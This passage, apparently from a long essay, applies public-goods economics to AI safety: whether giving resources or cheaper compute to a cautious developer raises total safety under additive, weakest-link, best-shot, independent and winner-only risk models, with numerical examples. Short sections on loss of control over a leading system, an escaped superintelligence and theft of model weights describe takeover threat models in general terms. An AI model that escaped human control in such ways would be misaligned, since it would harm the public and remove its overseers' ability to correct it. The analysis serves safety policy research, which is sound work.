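3. The other developers haven't increased their capability spending either, so they haven't cut safety.
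4. Each unit of safety spending now produces more than before, because some of it has moved to the more productive developer. G must therefore have risen, which contradicts the first step.

How much anyone cares about safety doesn't appear in the argument. Among contributors, skill alone decides the direction.

Both developers gain from a transfer when the recipient is more skilled. *STRATEGIC TRANSFERS AND PRIVATE PROVISION OF PUBLIC-GOODS* (Buchholz and Konrad, 1995) finds that a less productive party has an incentive to make large, unconditional transfers to a more productive one. The unconcerned developer in the 30/170 example would therefore gain by donating to its cautious rival. Companies don't usually do this, possibly because of distrust or a fear of strengthening a competitor.

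Becoming more productive at safety work can leave a developer worse off. Ihori (1996), in *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials*, found that high productivity doesn't necessarily bring a country high welfare. The 30/170 example shows how this can happen. If the cautious developer were only as productive as its rival, it would contribute nothing to safety and keep all 30 units for capability, and G would be 34. If its productivity doubles, it starts to contribute, and its rival responds by cutting safety and raising capability from 136 to 141.5. The cautious developer ends up with 26.5 units of capability and a G of 35.4, which it values less than the original outcome.

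Teaching a rival may do more for safety than taking its resources. If the cautious developer in the 30/170 example shared its methods and both became equally productive, its rival would spend 34 on safety and produce a G of 68, nearly double the original 35.4. Total capability spending would fall slightly, from 168.1 to 166. Ley similarly suggests that a poor country that spends nothing on cutting emissions would need very large transfers before it started, and that giving it cleaner technology would probably work better.

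Research may not have constant returns. A safety team might have three excellent ideas and nobody free to pursue a fourth. In Ley's counter-example, one party's first units are extremely productive but its returns fall quickly, while the other party's returns are constant. His formulas imply that when the first party's share of the combined resources rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the public good falls by about 8 per cent, even though that party's last unit still produces more than twice as much as the other's. The first party puts less than a tenth of its gain into the public good and keeps the rest, because its returns fall so quickly. The developer that does the best safety research today therefore may not be the one that would make the best use of more money.

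Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models is partly about how skilled developers are at that research. If the claim is right, a developer with weaker models gets less safety research from each dollar, and extra compute could make its research more productive. But the claim also implies that the developer with the best models has an advantage in safety research, and that developer might be unconcerned about safety.

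### Private benefits from safety work

A developer may gain from its own safety work regardless of how much is done in total. The work can help it recruit, improve its reputation, and reduce the damages it has to pay if something goes wrong. Its staff may also believe they ought to do the work themselves. Economists have good reason to take such motives seriously. Bernheim (1986) argued that assuming people care about their own contributions only through the total has untenable implications, and Andreoni wrote that a model without other motives has "little, if any, predictive power".

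Andreoni's rule that the total rises only if the recipient is the more altruistic party is easy to misread, because someone devoted to their own giving counts as less altruistic. The following steps show where the rule comes from:

1. Hold G fixed and give a developer one more unit. If it cares only about its capability and G, it puts the entire unit into shared safety work, as the neutrality proof showed.
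2. A developer that also benefits privately from contributing puts in only part of the unit. The more it has already contributed, the less it gains privately from contributing more, so it keeps some of the unit for capability.
3. Move one unit between two contributors. At the old G, the recipient adds its fraction of a unit and the other developer cuts by its own fraction.
4. If the recipient's fraction is larger, the developers now want to contribute more than the old G in total. They scale back as G rises, but G settles above its old level. If the recipient's fraction is smaller, G settles below it.

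A private benefit to the cautious developer from its own safety contribution can turn a neutral transfer into a harmful one. Suppose 0.1 ln g is added to its payoff, where g is its own contribution, and the unconcerned developer's payoff is unchanged. If the cautious developer has 50 units of resources and its rival has 150, each contributes 16.7 to safety, and the total, G, is 33.3. The cautious developer would then put 0.6 of an extra unit into safety if G stayed fixed, while its rival would cut safety by the full unit it lost. After 10 units move to the cautious developer, G falls to 32.7. The cautious developer's capability spending rises from 33.3 to 36.4, and its rival's falls from 133.3 to 130.9.

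If the unconcerned developer gets the private benefit instead, the same kind of transfer raises G. With resources of 70 and 130, moving 10 units to the cautious developer raises it from 40.6 to 42.5. The unconcerned developer keeps contributing for the sake of its reputation, so it now cuts its safety work by less than the 10 units it loses.

Private benefits still raise the amount of safety work. In the 50/150 example, G would be only 30.8 without one. Lancaster shows that enjoying one's own giving leads a person to give more, and that others offset only part of the increase. But a private benefit also makes it less useful to give more resources to the developer that receives it.

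At the extreme, developers contribute to shared safety work purely for private benefits and ignore what others do. The cautious developer might always spend 0.4 of its resources on this work and the unconcerned one 0.2. Moving 10 units from the unconcerned developer to the cautious one then adds 4 units of safety work and removes 2, whatever the starting point. If the cautious developer starts with 70 units and the unconcerned one with 130, total safety work rises from 54 to 56 and capability spending falls from 146 to 144. People make this calculation informally when they say that money does more good at a company that spends more of it on safety. It compares the developers' marginal safety shares, the fraction of an extra unit that each spends on safety. It is correct if neither developer would spend less on safety because the other had spent more.

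AI companies may well be closer to this extreme than to the theorem if they publish safety research mainly to attract staff. But a company that cares about the overall risk has a reason to leave some of the work to others. The most sincere developer would therefore be the most likely to do less safety work when a rival does more, and to do more when a rival does less.

The effect of a transfer also depends on which private benefit motivates the developer's safety work. Liability gives a company reason to make its own models safe, but it can meet its legal duties without publishing anything. A company that benefits from a reputation for good research has more reason to share its methods. Money given to a developer that fears lawsuits may therefore produce safer products but very little shared safety work.

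Private benefits from contributing also weaken the argument for concentrating resources. Dasgupta shows in *Why Praise Inequality?* that the 1997 case for inequality no longer holds when the public good is impure, meaning that contributors also benefit privately from their own contributions.

### Several kinds of safety work

Developers that spend similar amounts on safety may still spend it on different things. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, work through an example with two contributors and two public goods. In AI terms, developer A values research on models' internal workings twice as highly as testing for dangerous capabilities, and developer B has the opposite preference. They are equally concerned about safety overall. With 180 units between them, the results are:

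| Developer A's resources, out of 180 | Who funds what | Research on internals | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | B funds both | Falls from 45 to 40 | Falls from 90 to 80 |
| 20 to 60 | B funds both, A funds internals | 40 | 80 |
| 60 to 120 | A funds internals, B funds testing | Rises from 40 to 80 | Falls from 80 to 40 |
| 120 to 160 | A funds both, B funds testing | 80 | 40 |
| 160 to 180 | A funds both | Rises from 80 to 90 | Rises from 40 to 45 |

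Transfers are neutral in the second and fourth rows because both developers fund one of the goods, so each can offset the other's changes. In the middle row, they have no good in common. Moving resources to developer A then increases research on internals and reduces testing, but the total stays at 120. Total capability spending also stays the same, though A's share of it grows.

The middle row changes if one developer cares more about safety. Suppose the cautious developer spends 0.4 of its resources on research on internals, the unconcerned one spends 0.2 on testing, and neither funds any other safety work. Moving 10 units from the unconcerned developer to the cautious one adds 4 units of research on internals and removes 2 of testing, so total safety spending rises by 2 and capability spending falls by 2. This holds even if the developers start with 70 and 130 units, a split at which a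 transfer had no effect when both funded the same kind of safety work. Each developer's level of concern matters again when they specialise, because neither can rely on the other to do its kind of work.

Whether safety improves depends on how valuable the lost testing was. If the unconcerned developer was the only one checking models for a particular danger, losing 2 units of that work could matter more than gaining 4 units of other work. Cornes and Itaya find that voluntary funding usually produces the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little of them. In their example, when both parties have some resources, they could both gain by changing the mix and compensating each other unless the resources are split equally. This standard for judging the mix counts only the contributors' preferences, and the public might want a different one.

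A third developer that funds both kinds of work can restore neutrality, as the previous section explained, but Cornes and Itaya's example with three contributors suggests that such links are far from guaranteed. The example has 17 possible patterns of who funds what. Small transfers are neutral among all three contributors in only three of those patterns, and between one pair in eight more. AI safety involves more than two public goods, and developers can be linked through one and unconnected in the rest.

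### Effects by condition

The table shows the effect of moving resources from an unconcerned developer to a cautious one. It assumes constant returns throughout and equal skill except where noted. The last three rows apply when both developers contribute before and after the transfer.

| Condition | Effect on shared safety work | Effect on capability spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute to the same good and care only about the total and capability | None | None |
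| Only the cautious developer contributes | Rises | The unconcerned developer's falls by the full transfer; the total falls |
| Only the unconcerned developer contributes | Falls | The cautious developer's rises by the full transfer; the total rises |
| Neither contributes | None | Moves to the cautious developer; the total is unchanged |
| Both contribute and the cautious developer is more skilled | Rises | Rises at both |
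| Both contribute and the unconcerned developer is more skilled | Falls | Falls at both |
| Only the cautious developer gets a private benefit from contributing | Falls | Rises at the cautious developer and falls at its rival; the total rises |
| Only the unconcerned developer gets a private benefit from contributing | Rises | Rises at the cautious developer and falls at its rival; the total falls |
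| Both contribute only for private benefits, or each funds a different kind of work | Spending rises if the cautious developer has the higher marginal safety share; with different kinds of work, the mix also changes | The total falls by as much as safety spending rises |

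## What if the least safe developer decides the outcome?

The calculations so far add up each developer's contributions. That works for shared safety work, which every developer can use, but not for work that only makes a developer's own models safer, because rivals' models remain as dangerous as before.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets. His example is a low-lying island whose residents each build part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the level everyone gets. The search for a cure works roughly like this, because only the most successful laboratory's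 result matters.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, because a resident can't rely on a neighbour's high wall to make up for a low one. They fall short by more under the best-shot rule, because a laboratory can leave the cure to someone else. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, agreed with these predictions.

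AI safety has elements of both best-shot and weakest-link problems. A published breakthrough in controlling very capable systems would be close to a best shot. The safety of the models companies run is closer to a weakest link, if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

The table shows equilibrium safety levels under each rule for the two developers from the earlier examples, who have weights on safety of 0.4 and 0.2 and 100 units of resources each. The weakest-link levels are based on the assumption that the developers reach the equilibrium that is best for both.

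| How contributions combine | 100 units each | 10 units move to the cautious developer | 10 units move to the unconcerned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| Weakest link | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Best shot | 40 or 20 | 44 | 36 or 22 |

The best-shot rule gives the strongest case for funding the cautious developer. If each developer has 100 units, there are two equilibria. Either the cautious developer contributes 40 and its rival nothing, or the rival contributes 20 and the cautious developer nothing, because the cautious developer prefers getting 20 from its rival to contributing 40 itself. Once the cautious developer has 110 units, it would rather contribute 44 than rely on the 18 its rival would provide, so only the better equilibrium remains. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that transfers can resolve this kind of coordination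 problem.

### Transfers under the weakest link

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) gives the rule that produces the weakest-link row. Each party contributes either what the other party contributes or its own weight on the public good multiplied by its resources, whichever is smaller. The cautious developer would like a safety level of 40 and the unconcerned one a level of 20. The cautious developer stops at 20 because spending more wouldn't raise the minimum, and each developer puts its other 80 units into capability.

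Moving 10 units to the cautious developer leaves its rival with 90, of which the rival wants to spend 18 on safety. The cautious developer cuts its own safety spending to 18 and puts the savings into capability, so total capability spending rises from 160 to 164. Moving 10 units to the rival instead raises the safety level to 22 and lowers total capability spending to 156. The safety level is highest, at 26.7, when the rival has two thirds of the resources, because it cares half as much about safety and needs twice the resources before it wants the same level.

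Neutrality therefore fails when the lowest contribution sets the total. If the parties want sufficiently different amounts of the public good, a transfer to the party whose contribution limits the total can leave everyone better off, including the donor. Vicary wrote that gifts of this kind need "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, credit the formal analysis of such transfers to several works, including Cornes (1993), Vicary (1990), and Vicary and Sandler (2002).

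In the example with equal resources, the cautious developer would be worse off by its own standards if it gave its rival 10 units, because it would give up 12 units of capability to gain 2 of safety. Giving benefits the cautious developer only when the rival is small. Suppose the cautious developer has 150 units and its rival has 50, so the safety level is 10. The cautious developer does best by giving away 16.7 units, which raises the safety level to 13.3. The rival spends most of the gift on capability, raising that budget from 40 to 53.3. Neither calculation includes the harm to the cautious developer from facing a stronger competitor.

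Paying directly for the rival's safety work raises safety much more than giving the rival money. In AI, this could mean lending the rival a testing team or giving it software that blocks dangerous requests. With the same 150 and 50 units, the cautious developer's best choice is to spend 30 on its rival's safety and 30 on its own, which raises the safety level from 10 to 30. The rival stops paying for safety and spends all 50 of its own units on capability, but that is still less than it would spend on capability after a gift of money. If the cautious developer paid for less safety work than the rival would have wanted anyway, the rival would cut its own safety spending, and the help would have the same effect as money.

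Lei and colleagues compared money with direct help in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand, who played in pairs for 30 rounds. They chose the numbers so that both kinds of gift would, in theory, lead to the same result. But direct help produced more of the public good when the richer player had 8.25 of the pair's 10 units, and money produced more when the richer player had 6.25. Richer players who could choose between the two preferred to help directly, even when it wasn't in their interest.

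These figures probably overstate how much safety developers would reach if the least safe one decides the outcome. Cornes and Hartley show that every shared level of contribution, from zero up to the smallest level anyone wants, is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by contributing more or less than the others. The highest of these levels is best for everyone, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments don't support the assumption that people reach it. The students in New Zealand also generally contributed too little.

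A more serious problem is that the weakest-link rule counts every developer, however small. If the cautious developer had 190 units and its rival had 10, the safety level would be only 2. If the rival closed and its 10 units went to the cautious developer, the level would rise to 80. In reality, a company with very little compute can't build a catastrophically dangerous model, so shrinking a careless developer may make everyone safer once it falls below some threshold. Supporters of the strategy need a transfer large enough to keep the careless developer below that threshold.

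### Independent risks and winner-only risk

Models of AI development usually use the probability of disaster rather than a safety level. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares two assumptions. Below, sᵢ is the chance that developer i's system doesn't cause a disaster, and qᵢ is the chance that developer i wins the race.

- **Independent risks:** every developer can cause the disaster, whoever wins. The chance of avoiding it is s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.
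- **Winner-only risk:** only the winner can cause it. The chance of avoiding it is q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ.

Suppose the cautious developer has a 0.95 chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has a 0.70 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both avoid disaster is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Raising the cautious developer's chance to 0.98 gives 0.686, while raising the rival's to 0.75 instead gives 0.7125. Even if the cautious developer were perfectly safe, the combined chance would be only 0.70. The combined chance can't exceed the least safe developer's own chance unless other developers' care also changes what that developer does or how much damage it can cause.

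Under this assumption, a new competitor adds risk unless it makes the others safer. A third developer with a 0.95 chance of being safe would lower the overall chance of safety from 0.665 to 0.632. A cautious company therefore needs a reason to be at the frontier beyond the safety of its own models, such as producing research that others use or taking resources from less careful rivals.

The combined chance also depends on whether the two failures are independent. If the cautious developer's model failed only in circumstances where its rival's model failed too, for example because both relied on the same flawed training method, the combined chance would be 0.70. That is the weakest-link result, and improving the cautious developer's model would not raise it. If the two disasters could never happen together, the combined chance would be 0.65.

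The strategy works much better if only the winning developer's model can cause a disaster. If the developers are equally likely to win, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 0.825. Raising the cautious developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent lifts this to 0.85 without making either model safer. Improving the rival's model from 0.70 to 0.75 would have the same effect. When the cautious developer is far ahead, its own safety matters most, because the rival will probably never be in a position to cause a disaster.

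#### What a transfer does to each developer's risk

Taking resources from a careless developer has two opposing effects on its risk. It has less to spend on making its model safe, but the model is also less capable and so may need less safety work. Jensen and colleagues capture this in a formula for the odds of avoiding disaster, where odds of 19 to 1 mean a chance of 0.95:

odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (capability)^θ, where capability = B × (capability compute)^β

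A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and capability. The exponents α and β measure how quickly each responds to compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as a model becomes more capable, so it sets the size of the safety tax.

The next table puts numbers into these formulas. Each developer starts with 100 units and an even chance of winning, and 50 units then move to the cautious developer. Both α and β are 0.5, and each developer keeps its original split of resources between safety and capability.

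| θ | Chance of avoiding disaster, independent risks (0.665 before) | Chance of avoiding disaster, winner-only risk (0.825 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: capability doesn't make safety harder | 0.597 | 0.836 |
| 1: the two effects cancel | 0.665 | 0.858 |
| 2: capability makes safety much harder | 0.721 | 0.876 |

Under winner-only risk, the transfer helps in every row, mainly because the cautious developer's chance of winning rises to 63 per cent. Under independent risks, it helps only if θ is above 1, which means that losing resources makes the careless developer less dangerous. At θ = 0, the careless developer's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 0.70 to 0.62, while the cautious developer's rises by only 0.01. Nobody has measured θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe. A value above 1 seems plausible for dangers that come from capability itself, since a weak model can't escape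 human control or design a weapon, however little its developer spends on safety.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can change how they divide their resources, including by cutting corners when a rival gets stronger. In their simulations of winner-only risk, giving cheaper compute to the cautious developer improved safety more than giving it to its rival, provided the two disagreed enough about how hard safety is. Moderate differences in caution often weren't enough, and the result didn't carry over to independent risks. They tested these claims on many sets of values but didn't prove them.

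### Which assumption fits which danger?

#### Misuse of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't monitor those users or withdraw the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards protect the public only while every other model that could give the same help is at least as well guarded. Someone planning an attack needs just one model that is capable enough and will help. The danger therefore depends mostly on the least guarded of the sufficiently capable models, and a safety-concerned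 developer would do little to reduce it by winning the race.

Careful safeguards on the cautious leader's model delay the danger by the lag between that model and the first open-weight model with the same dangerous skill. Average test scores may be a poor guide to this lag. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. An open-weight model could therefore be a year behind overall but only a month behind in the skill that matters to an attacker.

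The effect on total safety also depends on which rival loses resources. Suppose a third developer with a 0.90 chance of avoiding disaster competes with the cautious developer for business customers, while the developer with the 0.70 chance publishes its weights and doesn't depend on either of them. Customers who switch from the third developer to the cautious one don't change the least safe developer's 0.70 chance. If the risks are independent, the total chance of avoiding disaster can't rise above 0.70, however many customers switch.

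#### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its capabilities without the developer's monitoring, much like the user of an open-weight model. Giving a cautious developer more compute can therefore increase the danger from theft, because the developer then has a more capable model to steal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper about rivalry between states, notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

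If several developers have equally capable models, a thief will choose the one with the worst security, and the weakest-link rule applies. If the cautious developer is clearly ahead, the outcome depends on its own security, and winner-only risk is a good description only if that developer can keep its weights secret. A transfer to the more careful company could still leave the world less safe if it pays for capability but not for guards, secure hardware and staff vetting.

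#### Loss of control over a leading system

Winner-only risk fits best here only under particular conditions. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. If this happened quickly, one developer's system could get so far ahead that nobody else's mattered. The outcome would then depend on how careful that developer was, so making a cautious winner more likely would be very valuable.

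They also allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt. Several companies might then have systems capable of escaping control, each with its own chance of doing so, and it would be better to assume that the risks are independent. A developer in second place could also lose control of its system before anyone had won. Counting only the winner's risk leaves out these cases because it treats every losing system as harmless.

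People who support a cautious frontier developer often assume, without saying so, that the race will end quickly and decisively. Those who expect several powerful systems to coexist for years should give less weight to who leads and more to the least careful developer that can still cause harm.

### Can a cautious leader defend against others?

Others can raise the ceiling that the least safe developer sets on total safety by limiting the damage its systems do. Brooks makes this objection to Hirshleifer's island in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointing out that a worried resident can build a wall around all of their own land, including the side that faces a careless neighbour.

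Brooks imagines a square island divided in half between two people, one worried and one careless. The worried resident has two sides' worth of coast to protect and adds a third wall through the middle. The careless neighbour can use the middle wall too, and needs to build only the remaining two sides' worth. Together they build five sides of wall, when four would have protected the whole island if they had agreed on a height. The worried resident can therefore defend against a careless neighbour, but this takes more wall than cooperating would.

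For AI, such a wall could be work to find and fix software flaws before attackers use them, or systems that detect a new disease early. If this work prevents a fraction d of the disasters that the unconcerned developer's system would cause, and the two developers' risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster becomes 0.95 × (0.70 + 0.30d). If d is one half, the chance rises from 0.665 to 0.81. Preventing about 7 per cent of the rival's disasters would do as much good as raising the cautious developer's own chance of avoiding disaster from 0.95 to 0.98. A cautious developer that already runs its own models carefully may do more good by spending its next dollar on defence than on making those models safer.

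Defences take time to build, so a lead is useful even if each developer's risk is independent of the others'. Suppose the leader needs 12 months with a highly capable model to build its defences, and until they are ready, a careless follower with an equally capable model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each month. The chance of a disaster before the defences are ready is 11 per cent if the follower is six months behind, and 4 per cent if it is ten months behind. The benefit disappears if the leader spends its lead on its next model instead of on defences.

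How well a cautious developer's AI could protect against less safe AI depends on the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyberattacks, and the same skills help defenders find flaws. Rendall and colleagues mention the worry that AI could favour attackers over defenders, for instance by making it possible to invent new biological weapons. A defender may need a vaccine, factories and months of distribution to counter a pathogen that an attacker needs to release only once. A defence against another developer's escaped superintelligence might work only if the cautious developer had a system that was at least as capable and stayed under control. To have such a system, the cautious developer would need to have nearly won the race already.

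A good defence still has to reach the people who need it. Lei and colleagues class finding a cure for an infectious disease as a best-shot problem and eradicating the disease as a weakest-link problem. Software repairs have the same two stages. One well-funded developer can find a flaw and write the repair for everyone, but an attacker can still get into any hospital or power company that hasn't installed it.

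## Does helping the cautious developer make its rivals cut corners?

A rival that loses compute or market share may test its models less carefully to keep up. The example in the previous section, which moved 50 units of compute, excluded this possibility because each developer kept its old split between safety and capability. If rivals do cut corners, the added danger could cancel the cautious developer's gains.

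In Jensen and colleagues' model, when compute gets cheaper for one developer, developers change how much they buy as well as how they split it. Whether it is wise to help the concerned developer then depends on why it is concerned. Helping a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve can work well, but helping one that just minds a disaster more than its rivals do is often worse than helping the rivals.

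### How the model works

This section uses the previous section's formulas for capability and for the odds of avoiding disaster. A and B are productivity at safety and capability, α and β are how quickly each responds to compute, and θ is how much harder capability makes safety. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because experiments show neural networks improving with compute in roughly this way, though for safety they had evidence from only a few benchmarks. They allow θ to be negative, which would mean that capability and safety go together. Their example is driverless cars, since few people would buy one that wasn't safe.

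All developers choose at the same time. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all capability, so one with 3 units against a rival's 2 wins 60 per cent of the time. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer a further amount, d, whoever caused it. If the risks are independent and σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, a developer's payoff is

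payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − the cost of its compute

A rise of one percentage point in σ is therefore worth q + d points to the developer. If d is zero, the developer cares about safety only because a disaster would destroy a prize it might win. If q, its chance of winning, drops from 0.5 to 0.4, it values safety 20 per cent less. For a developer with a d of 2, the same drop lowers the value of safety from 2.5 to 2.4, or 4 per cent, so falling behind weakens the motive for care proportionally more in developers that are less concerned about disaster.

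Extra capability is worth more to a developer when the race is close. If a developer's chance of winning is q, one per cent more capability raises that chance by q × (1 − q) percentage points, which is 0.25 in an even race and 0.09 when one side has a 90 per cent chance. Evenly matched developers therefore have the most reason to take compute away from safety.

No simple formula gives the equilibrium, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a guess, computes each developer's best reply to the other's last choice, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They accepted a claim without proof if it held at every combination of values they tried. The worked examples below solve the same equations for two developers, with α and β at 0.5, A at 10, B at 1 and a full compute price of 1. They illustrate the mechanisms and don't estimate the risk from any real developer.

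### Cheaper compute for everyone, or for one developer

If compute gets cheaper for identical developers, they buy more of it for both safety and capability. Multiplying both amounts by c multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ), so cheaper compute helps only if α is greater than θβ, meaning that safety improves faster with compute than the extra capability makes it harder. If α and β are equal, cheaper compute helps only when θ is below 1. For example, when a developer with a 0.90 chance of avoiding disaster quadruples both kinds of compute, its chance rises to 0.95 if θ is 0, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls to 0.82 if θ is 2. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, Jensen presents this as a restatement of the argument for slowing AI development.

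A large enough subsidy to a single developer can push the risk as close to zero as the funder likes, because the rival becomes practically unable to compete and the recipient can stop worrying about speed and spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm. The table shows what happens to two identical developers under winner-only risk when θ is 2 and d is zero.

| Price the recipient pays, compared with its rival | Recipient's chance of winning | Overall chance of avoiding disaster |
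|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0.935 |
| One half | 57% | 0.929 |
| One tenth | 71% | 0.923 |
| One hundredth | 83% | 0.930 |
| One thousandth | 89% | 0.947 |

At first the recipient spends much of its advantage on capability, which makes its model harder to keep safe. Even with a 99 per cent discount, the world is slightly less safe than with no subsidy. If each developer also has a d of 1, returning to the starting level takes a roughly hundredfold discount. A funder is unlikely to offer that to a company whose compute costs billions of dollars, so the promise of near-certain safety is of little practical use in this case. The smaller subsidies do little harm, reducing safety by about one percentage point.

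Jensen and colleagues also apply their claim about large subsidies to independent risks, but their equations imply an exception. If θ is 0, a rival with almost no capability is still as able to cause a disaster as before. With a d of 1, that rival's chance of avoiding a disaster would level off at 0.75, and no subsidy to the other developer could raise total safety above 0.75.

They also ask whom to help when one developer gets twice as much capability as the other from the same compute. Under winner-only risk, a half-price subsidy is better given to the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1. Under independent risks, this is true only if θ is high enough. A strong leader that gets further ahead is under less pressure and can take more care, whereas subsidising the laggard narrows the gap and gives both a reason to race. When θ is low, neither developer has to give up much safety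 to compete, and the main danger is that the laggard gives up on safety as it falls further behind, so helping the laggard is better. At the highest values of θ in their plots, subsidising nobody was best.

A cautious developer's position in the race may therefore matter as much as its caution. Funding it could reduce competitive pressure if it is well ahead, but increase that pressure if it is a little behind.

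### When concern means believing that safety is hard

In their main test of unequal concern, Jensen and colleagues give two developers different beliefs about A, the productivity of safety work. The concerned developer estimates A correctly. The unconcerned one overestimates how much safety work achieves, so it does too little of it. Each knows what the other believes.

The next table shows this for winner-only risk, with θ and d both zero. The unconcerned developer overestimates A twofold in the upper half of the table and tenfold in the lower half. "Safety" means a developer's true chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.

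| Overestimate | Who pays half price | Cautious developer's chance of winning | Cautious developer's safety | Rival's safety | Overall chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Neither | 48% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.681 |
| Twofold | Cautious developer | 58% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.717 |
| Twofold | Rival | 39% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.713 |
| Tenfold | Neither | 46% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.625 |
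| Tenfold | Cautious developer | 56% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.670 |
| Tenfold | Rival | 37% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.651 |

The rival does cut corners when the cautious developer gets cheaper compute. Its safety drops by about 0.02 because it is less likely to win and so has less to protect. But the cautious developer also cuts corners when the rival gets the subsidy. The rival with the tenfold error initially believes its safety is 0.93, when it is really 0.57.

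Jensen and colleagues found that helping the cautious developer was better than helping its rival at every combination of values they tried, as long as the developers' beliefs differed enough. The advantage was 0.004 in the upper half of the table and 0.019 in the lower half. A developer that thinks safety is nearly free will spend almost none of a subsidy on it.

When the gap was modest, the answer depended on the other values. In some of their cases, helping the less concerned developer was better, and they conclude that subsidizing a somewhat more concerned developer often lowers safety. The less concerned developer takes more risks when its competitor gets stronger, while the more concerned one makes fewer compromises when it falls behind. A small difference in belief may not make up for that. The result for large gaps also doesn't carry over to independent risks.

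#### How much corner-cutting would cancel the gain?

Take the previous section's example of winner-only risk, in which the cautious developer's safety was 0.95, its rival's was 0.70, and moving the odds of winning from 50/50 to 60/40 raised the overall chance from 0.825 to 0.85. To find the point at which corner-cutting cancels the gain, call the rival's new chance x:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × x = 0.825, so x = 0.6375

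The shift makes the world safer unless the rival's chance falls from 0.70 to below about 0.64. The gain also disappears if the rival's chance stays at 0.70 but racing harder lowers the cautious developer's from 0.95 to 0.91.

The more the odds shift toward the cautious developer, the further the rival's chance of avoiding disaster has to fall to cancel the benefit, because the rival can cause a disaster only if it wins. The break-even chance is 0.67 when the odds are 55/45 and 0.325 when they are 80/20. Once the cautious developer has an 87 per cent chance of winning, the overall chance of avoiding disaster stays above 0.825 even if the rival's model would certainly cause one.

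The gap between the developers matters just as much. If the cautious developer's own chance were 0.75, a fall in its rival's from 0.70 to 0.69 would almost cancel the 60/40 shift. In the upper half of the table above, where the gap is also small, the shift in the odds adds only 0.002 to the overall chance and the rival's corner-cutting takes away 0.008. The total still rises because cheaper compute makes the cautious developer's own model safer, which adds 0.041. Someone who supports a developer mainly to keep a rival from winning therefore needs to believe that its systems would be much safer than the rival's. Under independent risks, a shift in the odds has no value of its own, and any fall in the rival's safety is a loss unless another improvement offsets it.

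### When concern means minding a disaster more

Two developers might agree about how hard safety is but disagree about how bad a disaster would be (d). In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues give one developer a higher d than the other and find that subsidising the less concerned one is better in many cases, a result they call counterintuitive.

In the following example, the risks are independent and θ = 0. The cautious developer has d = 1, its rival has d = 0, and both are right about A.

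| Who pays half price | Cautious developer's safety | Rival's safety | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.506 |
| Cautious developer | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.529 |
| Rival | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.563 |

A point of safety is worth q + d to a developer, where q is its chance of winning and d is the cost it would bear in a disaster. When the rival gets the subsidy, the cautious developer's chance of winning drops from 50 to 41 per cent, but the value of safety to it falls by only 6 per cent, because it would still bear the full cost of a disaster. Its safety rises slightly, since its own care is worth more when the rival is less likely to cause a disaster. When the cautious developer gets the subsidy, the value of safety to the rival falls by 17 per cent, because the chance of winning is the rival's only reason to be careful. The rival was also less safe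 to begin with, so extra safety work achieves more there.

A strong safety tax can reverse this, because cheap compute then makes the rival's model more dangerous. At higher values of θ, Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the more concerned developer was better only under some combination of favourable conditions: productive safety work that responded slowly to extra compute, unproductive capability work that responded quickly, and compute that was expensive to begin with. In one plotted case, subsidising the less concerned developer was better at every θ. When they made safety work ten times as productive and capability work half as productive, subsidising the more concerned developer was better at high values of θ.

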